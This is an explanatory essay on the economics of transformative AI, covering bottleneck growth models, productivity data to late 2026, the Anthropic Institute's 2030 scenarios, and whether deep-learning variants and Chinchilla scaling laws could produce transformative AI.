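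Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some kinds of work. For software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, the rise would be less than 1%. For cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, it would be 18%. The calculation leaves out what displaced workers could produce in other jobs. If the displaced cognitive workers doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs, without any extra capital, the gain would be about 48% instead of 18%. This omission is also why the calculation gives a doubling of output where the cost index gives a fourfold rise.

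They then simulate an economy in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

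Weak links mostly delay the acceleration in these simulations. Even in the slow version, growth eventually approaches 19% a year if the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow version, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years.

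Much therefore depends on which tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some jobs for at least several decades, for example rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sports. Capable robots could do the rewiring and might remove many other physical bottlenecks. They would help less where customers specifically want a person, as sports fans probably do.

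Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes Jones and Tonetti's timing. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than they assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post gives their fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, but the figure in their March 2026 draft is 9.6%. They marked that draft as preliminary and warned that the numbers might change, so its dates are much less reliable than its general argument.

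AI could still be dangerous if growth were slow. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward. Breaking one link can break the whole chain, so someone could do great harm with AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

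### Experiments and approvals in research

Benjamin Jones applies the bottleneck argument to science. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise his 2025 paper, even with unlimited machine intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people's willingness to adopt the results. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he relates this to Baumol's cost disease, in which work that is hard to make more productive takes up a growing share of costs.

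If a new drug needs two years of analysis and planning and eight years of trials and approval, AI that did the first part instantly would make development only 1.25 times as fast. Jones concludes that AI able to do a broad range of research tasks would matter more than AI that is brilliant at a few.

AI could shorten some of the waiting. Better predictions might let a laboratory run fewer experiments, and robots could run them day and night. Mullainathan and Rambachan expect algorithms to change scientific methods too, by turning researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses and by updating models continually as data arrive. Agrawal and colleagues think Jones's analysis might not fully capture such gains. But AI can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, and a regulator may have good reasons to require such a trial.

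### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have only a small effect on productivity over the next decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he assumes that AI can profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

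Multiplying the share of tasks AI takes over by the cost savings on those tasks is a standard approximation that works well for small changes, but the result is only as good as those two numbers. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. If AI took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same rule would give a rise of 25%.

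Acemoglu based his assumptions on what early language models could do and how much firms saved by using them. His estimate is therefore a sensible guide to the gradual adoption of similar tools, but a poor one to later AI, which could do a larger share of tasks at a lower cost. It also leaves out entirely new products and faster research, although he discusses reasons to expect modest effects from these too.

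### Slow adoption

Even AI that could do most work might spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how people and organisations work, and they expect the last to take decades. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after their owners had redesigned buildings and production lines to suit the motors, which took about forty years.

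A model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb suggests that such delays arise partly because most firms organise work so that it rarely requires anyone to solve unusual problems. A sudden supply of genius-level AI would therefore be partly wasted until managers changed their procedures. The law can also prevent adoption, for example by reserving some judicial and legal work for people. The 2025 release of Epoch AI's *GATE* did not yet include such restrictions, so its projections could be too fast for heavily regulated industries.

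AI might spread faster than electricity because it could do much of the work needed to adopt it. An AI agent that can use ordinary software and follow written instructions could start work in an existing office, much as a new employee does. It could also rewrite old programs, reorganise records and train staff. New firms could build their procedures around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

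People have taken up chatbots quickly, but opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital. The argument for fast adoption is most convincing for office work already done on a computer, and weaker where adoption depends on new buildings, legal liability or public trust.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

In three economic scenarios that the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory combine bottlenecks and slow adoption in one model of the American economy. Anthropic, the institute's parent company, sells AI and so has an interest in what people expect from it, though the authors say the views are their own. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios or present them as predictions.

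The model treats each piece of work separately, such as the review of one contract, and sets σ at 0.5. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. Its effect on productivity depends mainly on how many tasks it can help with, how much of that work people actually do with it, and how much more productive it makes them. Multiplying these three numbers by labour's 60% share of income gives the approximate rise in TFP. In the middle scenario,

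0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which corresponds to a 57% gain in productivity. This is essentially Acemoglu's calculation with larger numbers.

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable, so people invest more. Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work, mostly in other occupations. Unemployment rises because wages in cognitive jobs adjust slowly and workers need time to switch occupations, such as from software engineer to electrician.

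| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
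| TFP growth over the past year (1.0% without AI) | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

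In the extreme scenario, growth accelerates throughout the period, averaging about 10% a year from mid-2026 and reaching 15% in the final year. TFP growth is then seven times its rate without AI, above the three to five times that some economists use as the threshold for transformative AI. The substantial scenario falls short of that threshold, and none of the three scenarios reaches Cotra's 20%.

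In the extreme scenario, the bottleneck raises wages by a third in jobs that AI can't do, because that work becomes scarce relative to everything else. Cognitive workers lose about as much as other workers gain, so total labour income barely changes and nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

Growth also depends on how quickly the economy can add that capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% above the path without AI. It would be 21% above if the supply of capital were less responsive, and 43% above if investors supplied any amount at the usual return.

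The model does not imply that 15% growth would last. AI's share of the work follows an S-shaped curve that levels off once AI does all cognitive work, and tasks outside cognitive occupations would still limit output. Korinek and his co-authors stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which could remove some of those limits.

### Why faster research adds so little

AI speeds up research in this model too, but the speedup has almost no effect by 2030. The economy spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so in the extreme scenario research spending is 32% higher because GDP is 32% higher. Ideas get harder to find, so a permanent rise of that size would eventually increase the stock of ideas by only about 10%, and most of the increase would take decades. By 2030, the stock is 0.6% larger than without AI.

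Korinek and his co-authors also leave out feedback in which new ideas improve AI. They choose the pace of AI progress in each scenario, so any gains from AI improving AI are already included in that pace. The model therefore can't produce an intelligence explosion or a mathematical singularity, and they say the research effects it estimates are probably a lower bound.

Korinek also helped write the model by Davidson and colleagues, in which such feedback can lead to a singularity within six years. The 2030 scenarios leave out most of this feedback, so their small research effect is weak evidence that it will remain unimportant. But they also leave out financial crises, falling consumer demand and political conflict, any of which could make growth slower than the scenarios suggest.

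### What American adults expect

The same team surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to compare the scenarios with public opinion. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Fifty-two percent expected that by 2030 AI could run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected that it could make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40% thought it never would.

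Survey respondents also estimated how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, how often it would replace workers and how long those workers would need to find new jobs. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. When each person's answers are put into the model, the median result is GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and growing by 5.3% a year, close to the substantial scenario. In the middle half of results, the GDP gain ranges from 3% to 19%.

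Respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and only 3,259 answered all the questions needed for this calculation. The median answer from workers in cognitive jobs also depended on how the survey put the question. It implied that AI could do 71% of cognitive work by 2030 when they considered the eight tasks, but 27% when they considered their own working hours. The calculation uses the answers about the eight tasks, so it could overstate the growth people would expect based on their own jobs.

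All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. They diverge mostly after 2027, and the authors conclude that nobody can yet rule out any of the three.

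## What economic data show so far

Economists can't tell from economic data up to late 2026 which of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios is right. But they can measure how far the economy still is from the thresholds for transformative AI, and look for early changes in productivity that AI might explain.

### World growth

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after growing by 3.5% in 2025 (Business Standard, *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook*, 2026). These rates are close to the average since 1973. Growth would have to be more than six times the 2026 rate to reach the lower end of Cotra's range of 20 to 30%.

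AI already affects these figures, mainly through spending on data centres and chips. The IMF thought strong AI investment was offsetting the damage from war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel. A new data centre adds to GDP while a company is building it, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. This growth can also reverse. The IMF warned that investors might lose faith in AI's profitability, and The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the IMF's forecasts assume the boom in AI demand will moderate.

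The investment boom helps some countries much more than others. The United States and China account for over three quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, while countries such as South Korea and Malaysia gain by supplying it. Imports reduce the boost to American GDP, which counts only what the country produces. The IMF expected the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

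### American productivity

If AI makes workers more productive, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should rise faster. In American businesses outside farming, it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

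The pandemic distorted part of that period, because low-paid workers lost their jobs first and their absence raised average output per hour. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, therefore looks at the period since mid-2022 and also finds growth of about 2.2% a year. If that rate lasted a decade, output per head would be about 7% higher at the end than at the 2010s rate of 1.5% a year.

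This is a clear improvement on a weak period, but it only brings American productivity growth back to roughly its long-run average, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts at 2.1% a year since 1947.

Labour productivity also rises when companies give workers more equipment or run existing equipment for longer hours. TFP growth excludes capital's contribution, and some economists also adjust it for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, makes this adjustment. Of the 2.5% annual growth in output per hour since the start of 2023, it attributes 1.3 percentage points to investment and more intensive use, and only 0.7 points to TFP.

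| American businesses, growth a year | 1996–2004 | Before the recent rise | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour (Li) | 3.3% | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 2.5% (2023 to mid-2026) |
| TFP (Li) | 2% | 0.5% (2005–2022) | 0.7% (2023 to mid-2026) |
| TFP (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | – | 0.6% (2007–2019) | 1.0% (2019–2025) |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' TFP series shows a larger improvement than Li's, but the latest figures are weak. Its *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports growth of 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity*, shows TFP rising by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026, but falling by 0.4% after adjustment for more intensive use of workers and equipment. Technology is unlikely to have got worse that year, so the fall more likely reflects how noisy the measure is over short periods.

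### Whether AI is the cause

Productivity growth sped up before generative AI could have had much effect. Syverson dates the change to mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses at a higher rate as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers into more productive firms. He concludes that AI was probably not the only initial cause, though it could be contributing now.

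Economists may be looking at the wrong kind of AI. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the researcher Daniel Rock, who thinks that the machine learning of the 2010s is probably showing up in today's statistics and that generative AI is still too new to show up in them. This would explain the timing, but it would also mean that the recent figures contain little information about the systems that might become transformative. Rock and the essay's author co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, so neither is disinterested.

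Errors in counting workers could account for some of the rise. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* describes how employers may include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give government surveys but leave them out of unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. Statisticians use those records to correct the surveys and may therefore count too few hours of work, which would make output per hour look higher than it is.

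Comparing industries gives a more direct test, because AI should have helped most where firms use it most. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to national productivity growth changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025, and compared that change with the Census Bureau's figures for AI adoption in 2025. Sectors with higher adoption tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance.

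Retail weakens the correlation because its productivity accelerated although few retailers had adopted AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles. Syverson rightly warns against relying on this result, because dropping the one sector that doesn't fit usually makes a pattern look stronger. Li found that professional services contributed more in 2024–2025 than in 2006–2019, but that information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not.

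Some economists are more confident that AI is responsible. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, estimated in February 2026 that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, and argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". He also cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth (Fortune, 2026). A March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* notes that the economist Jason Furman had also come to agree that AI was visible in the national figures. The official estimate for 2025 is now 2.3%, lower than Brynjolfsson's, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

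### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has a bet on this question with Robert Gordon, an economist who doubts that new inventions will raise growth as much as electricity and the combustion engine did. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm businesses averages over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, according to Marketplace (2025), though Brynjolfsson considers it "more of a reputational bet". When they made the bet, Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. Syverson's more recent figure for that decade is 1.5%.

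Brynjolfsson is well ahead. By the third quarter of 2026, growth had averaged 2.2% a year over 6.75 of the ten years. To finish at exactly 1.8%, productivity would need to grow over the remaining 3.25 years at

(10 × 1.8% − 6.75 × 2.2%) / 3.25 ≈ 1.0% a year

which is slower than it grew between 2007 and 2019. On Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, 14 forecasters gave him a 66% chance. That looks cautious, although later revisions to the data could still narrow his lead.

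If he wins, it will show that Gordon was too pessimistic about productivity, but not that AI was the reason. The required 1.8% growth is also below the average since 1947, so productivity could reach it without growing unusually fast.

### From faster tasks to a larger economy

Studies of individual workers show much larger gains than the national figures. Customer service agents in Brynjolfsson's research became up to 34% more productive after they started using a language model. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 software developers were producing pull requests (proposed code changes) at 2.09 times their baseline rate.

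Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. To release a product, people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and fit it together with everything else.

Even a large gain in one industry has little effect on the whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP in Jones and Tonetti's figures. If new releases were as valuable as existing ones, 30% more of them would give GDP a one-time increase of about 0.6%, or 0.2 percentage points of growth a year over three years. If the value of software had doubled, as pull requests did, GDP would have risen by about 2%.

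AI also has to spread to other industries and change how they work. In the Census Bureau's business survey, the share of American firms using AI recently rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Adoption is highest in information, finance and professional services, and lowest in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants. A firm counts as a user even if AI changes very little of what it does, so this share is a poor measure of how much work AI performs.

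In a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect on their earnings. This figure could understate the gain to the economy, because competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers. It could also overstate the gain, because a firm can increase its earnings by taking customers from a rival without the economy producing more.

### Unpaid services and unrecorded investment

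GDP leaves out some of AI's benefits because it mainly records what people pay for. Someone who used to pay an adviser $200 to explain a contract might now ask a free chatbot. If the answer is just as good, they get the same help and keep the $200, but the sale disappears from GDP. If the chatbot's answer is better, GDP doesn't record the improvement either. Coyle and Poquiz call this the "AI measurement gap" and, according to Agrawal and colleagues, propose broader measures of welfare and faster data collection to deal with it.

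The productivity figures cover even less than GDP does, because they include only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of American GDP. The rest comes mostly from government, non-profit organisations and households. AI could therefore improve public schools or charitable hospitals without directly affecting the figure that will settle Brynjolfsson's bet.

Statisticians also miss much of the investment that companies make to use AI well. Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns five of them to redesign its procedures. If its recorded output falls from 100 units to 95, its productivity appears to fall by 5%, even though those five people are building something valuable. When they finish, they return to their usual work, and the better procedures raise output to 110 units. Productivity then appears to jump, partly because nobody recorded the earlier investment as capital.

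Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this fall and later rise the productivity J-curve. For other technologies, they found that official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade, with a total error of 10% or more. If AI follows the same pattern, weak productivity growth now is compatible with large gains later. But this makes the theory hard to test, because its supporters can explain both slow and fast growth.

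Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a general purpose technology, which many industries can use and build on, and a new method of invention. Past technologies of this kind raised productivity growth as they spread, which is another reason to expect later gains.

These measurement problems could hide an effect of the size economists are looking for, but not explosive growth. An error that accumulates to 10% over ten years is about one percentage point a year. Measured world growth is 3.1%, so statisticians would have to be missing about 17 percentage points every year for growth to have reached Cotra's threshold unnoticed.

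### A small effect or the start of a large one

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the chance that the American economy has entered a productivity boom. Its statistical model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth, and calculates which better fits recent data. With data up to the end of 2025, the chance of being in a high-growth period was 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP.

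When the bank's economists ran the model on data only up to 1997, labour productivity again gave the more optimistic result and neither measure was conclusive, although the computer and internet boom had already begun. They take this as grounds for cautious optimism, but it is only one precedent, chosen because people now know that a boom followed. The model also can't detect a transformation, because its high-growth period represents growth like that of the late 1990s.

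The first few years of data are hard to interpret, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in one future AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth every year, while in another it adds 0.1 points in the first year and its contribution then doubles annually. After three years, AI has raised output by about 0.6% in the first future and 0.7% in the second. That difference of 0.1 points is half the size of the latest revision to American productivity growth for 2025 alone, which was 0.2 points. In the eighth year, AI adds 12.8 points to growth in the second future and still 0.2 in the first.

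The current data therefore fit both a modest improvement and the beginning of a much larger one. A sustained rise in TFP growth, greatest in the industries that use AI most, would be evidence for the larger one. If AI's contribution were doubling every year, economists would notice before growth reached 20%, because in the fifth year that contribution would exceed the entire rise in productivity growth since the 2010s.

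### The remaining distance to each threshold

Some definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's condition on tasks and his concept of PASTA, depend on what AI could do, so growth statistics can't show whether AI has met them. Economists can compare the thresholds in the table below with published figures.

The economists' threshold of 3 to 5 times historical TFP growth depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the historical average. In Li's figures, TFP grew four times as fast in 1996–2004 as in 2005–2022, so the internet boom would count as transformative if the later period were the baseline. The table uses a baseline of 1% a year, which is the Anthropic Institute's assumption for growth without AI.

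Trammell and Korinek would also count a collapse in labour's share of income as transformative. In American nonfarm businesses, that share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The decline is consistent with AI replacing workers, but Nordhaus had already found income shifting from labour to capital after 2000, long before today's AI.

| Threshold | Current value | Remaining gap |
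|---|---|---|
| World growth of 20–30% a year (Cotra) | 3.1%, IMF forecast for 2026 | 6 to 10 times as fast |
| World growth of 10% a year for decades, probably enough for Karnofsky's rough definition | 3.1%, IMF forecast for 2026 | About 3 times as fast, and lasting |
| American growth above 20% a year (Nordhaus) | 2.3%, IMF forecast for 2026 | Almost 9 times as fast |
| TFP growth of 3–5% a year, from a baseline of 1% (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 0.8% in the United States in 2025 | About 4 to 6 times as fast |
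| Collapse in labour's share of income (Trammell and Korinek) | 53.0% in American nonfarm businesses | No exact threshold |
| For comparison: American output per hour growing 3.3% a year, as in 1996–2004 | 2.5% a year since 2023 | 0.8 percentage points |
| For comparison: American productivity growth above 1.8% a year in 2020–2029 (the bet) | 2.2% a year so far | None, if growth averages more than about 1.0% until the end of 2029 |

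## Why transformative AI might come from variants of deep learning

Most people who expect AI to cross these thresholds in the next few decades think developers will get there by extending today's methods. That assumption has stronger and weaker forms, and the weaker ones need much less evidence.

### What counts as a variant

A variant of current deep learning is a system that still gets most of its ability from a large trained neural network, even if its developers change the network's design, training signal, memory or tools. One way to test a doubtful case is to imagine replacing the trained weights with random numbers. A chatbot with a calculator would be left with only the calculator, so it counts as a variant. Deep Blue does not count, because it had no neural network and would play chess as well as before.

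| Change | Variant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Yes | Training still adjusts the same kind of weights |
| Search engines, code interpreters and other tools | Yes | The network decides when to use them and what to do with the results |
| Notes and other memory outside the network | Yes | The network writes and reads them |
| A replacement for the transformer | Yes, if it is still a large trained network | Only the arrangement of the layers changes |
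| A network that writes its own rules or programs | Yes | The rules come from what it learned |
| A hand-built symbolic system | No | People supply the knowledge and the rules |
| Brain emulation, a simulation of a scanned brain | No | The scan supplies the structure |

Changes outside the network can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its GPT-5.6 Sol model did on a test made of small, unfamiliar games. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the same weights.

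### Three claims of different strength

People who say that TAI will come from deep learning may mean any of these claims:

- **Deep learning can suffice.** Some variant, given enough computing power and data, would be transformative.
- **Deep learning will get there first.** It will produce TAI before any other approach does.
- **If TAI comes soon, deep learning will produce it.**

The claim that deep learning will produce TAI first is the strongest, because anyone who accepts it must also accept the other two. The claim about TAI arriving soon is much weaker, because it doesn't predict that TAI will come soon, or at all. Suppose someone gives deep learning a 10% chance of producing TAI within ten years and all other approaches together a 1% chance. She thinks TAI probably won't arrive in that time, but that if it does, there is a 91% chance it will come from deep learning.

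The main argument for this weaker claim is that a rival approach would have to catch up with deep learning. Someone would have to invent it, make it work on small problems, and then find the engineers, chips and money to scale it up, which deep learning already has. The argument could fail if AI systems built with deep learning discovered a quite different method and developed it within months. Even then, deep learning would have started the transition, and the systems that made the discovery might already meet the definition of TAI based on automated research.

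Safety researchers often need only the weaker claim. In 2016, Paul Christiano used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance of this (above 10%) and argued that research on aligning AI (making it act as people intend) should focus on this case. Researchers could start at once, because they could already write code that might become such a system given enough computing power. Much of their work would probably still apply if the eventual system contained a new idea or two.

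Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment research is worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years, because few other people will have had time to work on the problem. If there were a 20% chance of this, about 70% of the research's expected value would come from that case. Powerful AI is also most likely to be prosaic AGI if it arrives that early, so a researcher could doubt that deep learning will ever be enough and still choose to study neural networks.

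The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, reasoned similarly. Christiano noted that some of its researchers thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Yet MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk, calls it plausible that future AGI will share many qualities with present-day machine learning, and examines how to make such systems act as intended.

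The weaker claim alone doesn't help forecasters estimate when TAI will arrive. They also need to know how likely it is that deep learning can suffice, and how much more computing power and invention it would take.

### Karnofsky's guess in 2016

In the 2016 post in which he defined transformative AI, Karnofsky distinguished between intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, and the algorithms that perform them. If reading the scientific literature, choosing a question and designing an experiment each need a fundamentally different algorithm, AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights. If the brain instead reuses a small set of algorithms with minor changes, a few general methods could bring rapid progress in almost everything.

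He thought that neuroscience was compatible with either possibility. Most of AI's history looked like the specialised one, but recent deep learning results had begun to look like the general one. On a standard image recognition test, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Deep learning had also cut errors in speech recognition, and one system had learned to play many Atari games at a human level without separate tuning for each game.

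Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that deep learning, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs of comparable scope and generality, would be enough for transformative AI. He relied heavily on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He admitted that they were his friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample of researchers. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list didn't seem especially long, and several of the problems looked as if they might share a solution.

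Two of the weaknesses he mentioned have since become much smaller. He warned that unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, might prove very difficult and slow the whole field down, but pretraining models to predict the next token has worked extremely well for text. He had also heard that symbolic and logical reasoning was hard to build into neural networks, yet mathematics is now one of their strongest areas.

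It is harder to say how many of the breakthroughs he had in mind have happened. The transformer, large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning on reasoning were all important, but each is an advance within deep learning and arguably smaller than deep learning. If so, AI has come a long way since 2016 without any of the one to three breakthroughs. They may still be necessary, and one as large as deep learning might replace it. His guess is therefore a weaker claim about deep learning than the assumption that its variants can suffice.

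Developments since 2016 support the idea of a few general algorithms, because similar networks and training procedures now work for essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs. But the training data is often specialised. If developers need a new collection of graded tasks for every profession, progress could still require a lot of separate work on data, even if the algorithms are general.

### How scaling laws work

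The best-known quantitative evidence for deep learning is that a language model's error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

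L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, a sentence about pouring tea could continue with "cup" or "mug". The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

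The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published fit their own data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the paper's graphs and found two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the fitting program had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors later confirmed. Their corrected formula is

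L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives

482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.081

2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.075

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.974

A loss of 1.974 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric average). A perfect predictor would give it about 16%.

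| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
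| Chinchilla with 10,000 times the compute | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, is four times as large as Chinchilla but has a higher predicted loss because it was trained on much less text. Developers had been following a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, under which ten times as much compute should go into a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than this ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

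The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns to compute. Halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 50 times as much compute, and halving it again takes about 2,500 times the original amount.

The formula's advice on how to balance text and weights seems sound even beyond the models used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of text to weights hardly changes as compute grows. The formula's predictions of the loss are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that they got worse the further the test runs were from the runs used to fit the formula. The standard error of E is also 0.03, nearly as large as the difference between the last two rows of the table. Those rows illustrate the shape of the curve and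 are not forecasts.

### From lower loss to ability

Low loss matters because of what it lets a model do, but the formula has no term for abilities such as repairing a program or proving a theorem. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether a model solves a hard problem, and the probability the model gives the correct token rises from 1% to 90%. The model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045.

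Tasks with many steps can also make steady progress look sudden. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 50 steps in a row about 0.5% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will succeed 61% of the time.

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows that loss is a useful but imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.026 lower, yet it averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. But Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% and Gopher scored 37%. Both were poor at it, since guessing would give about 25%.

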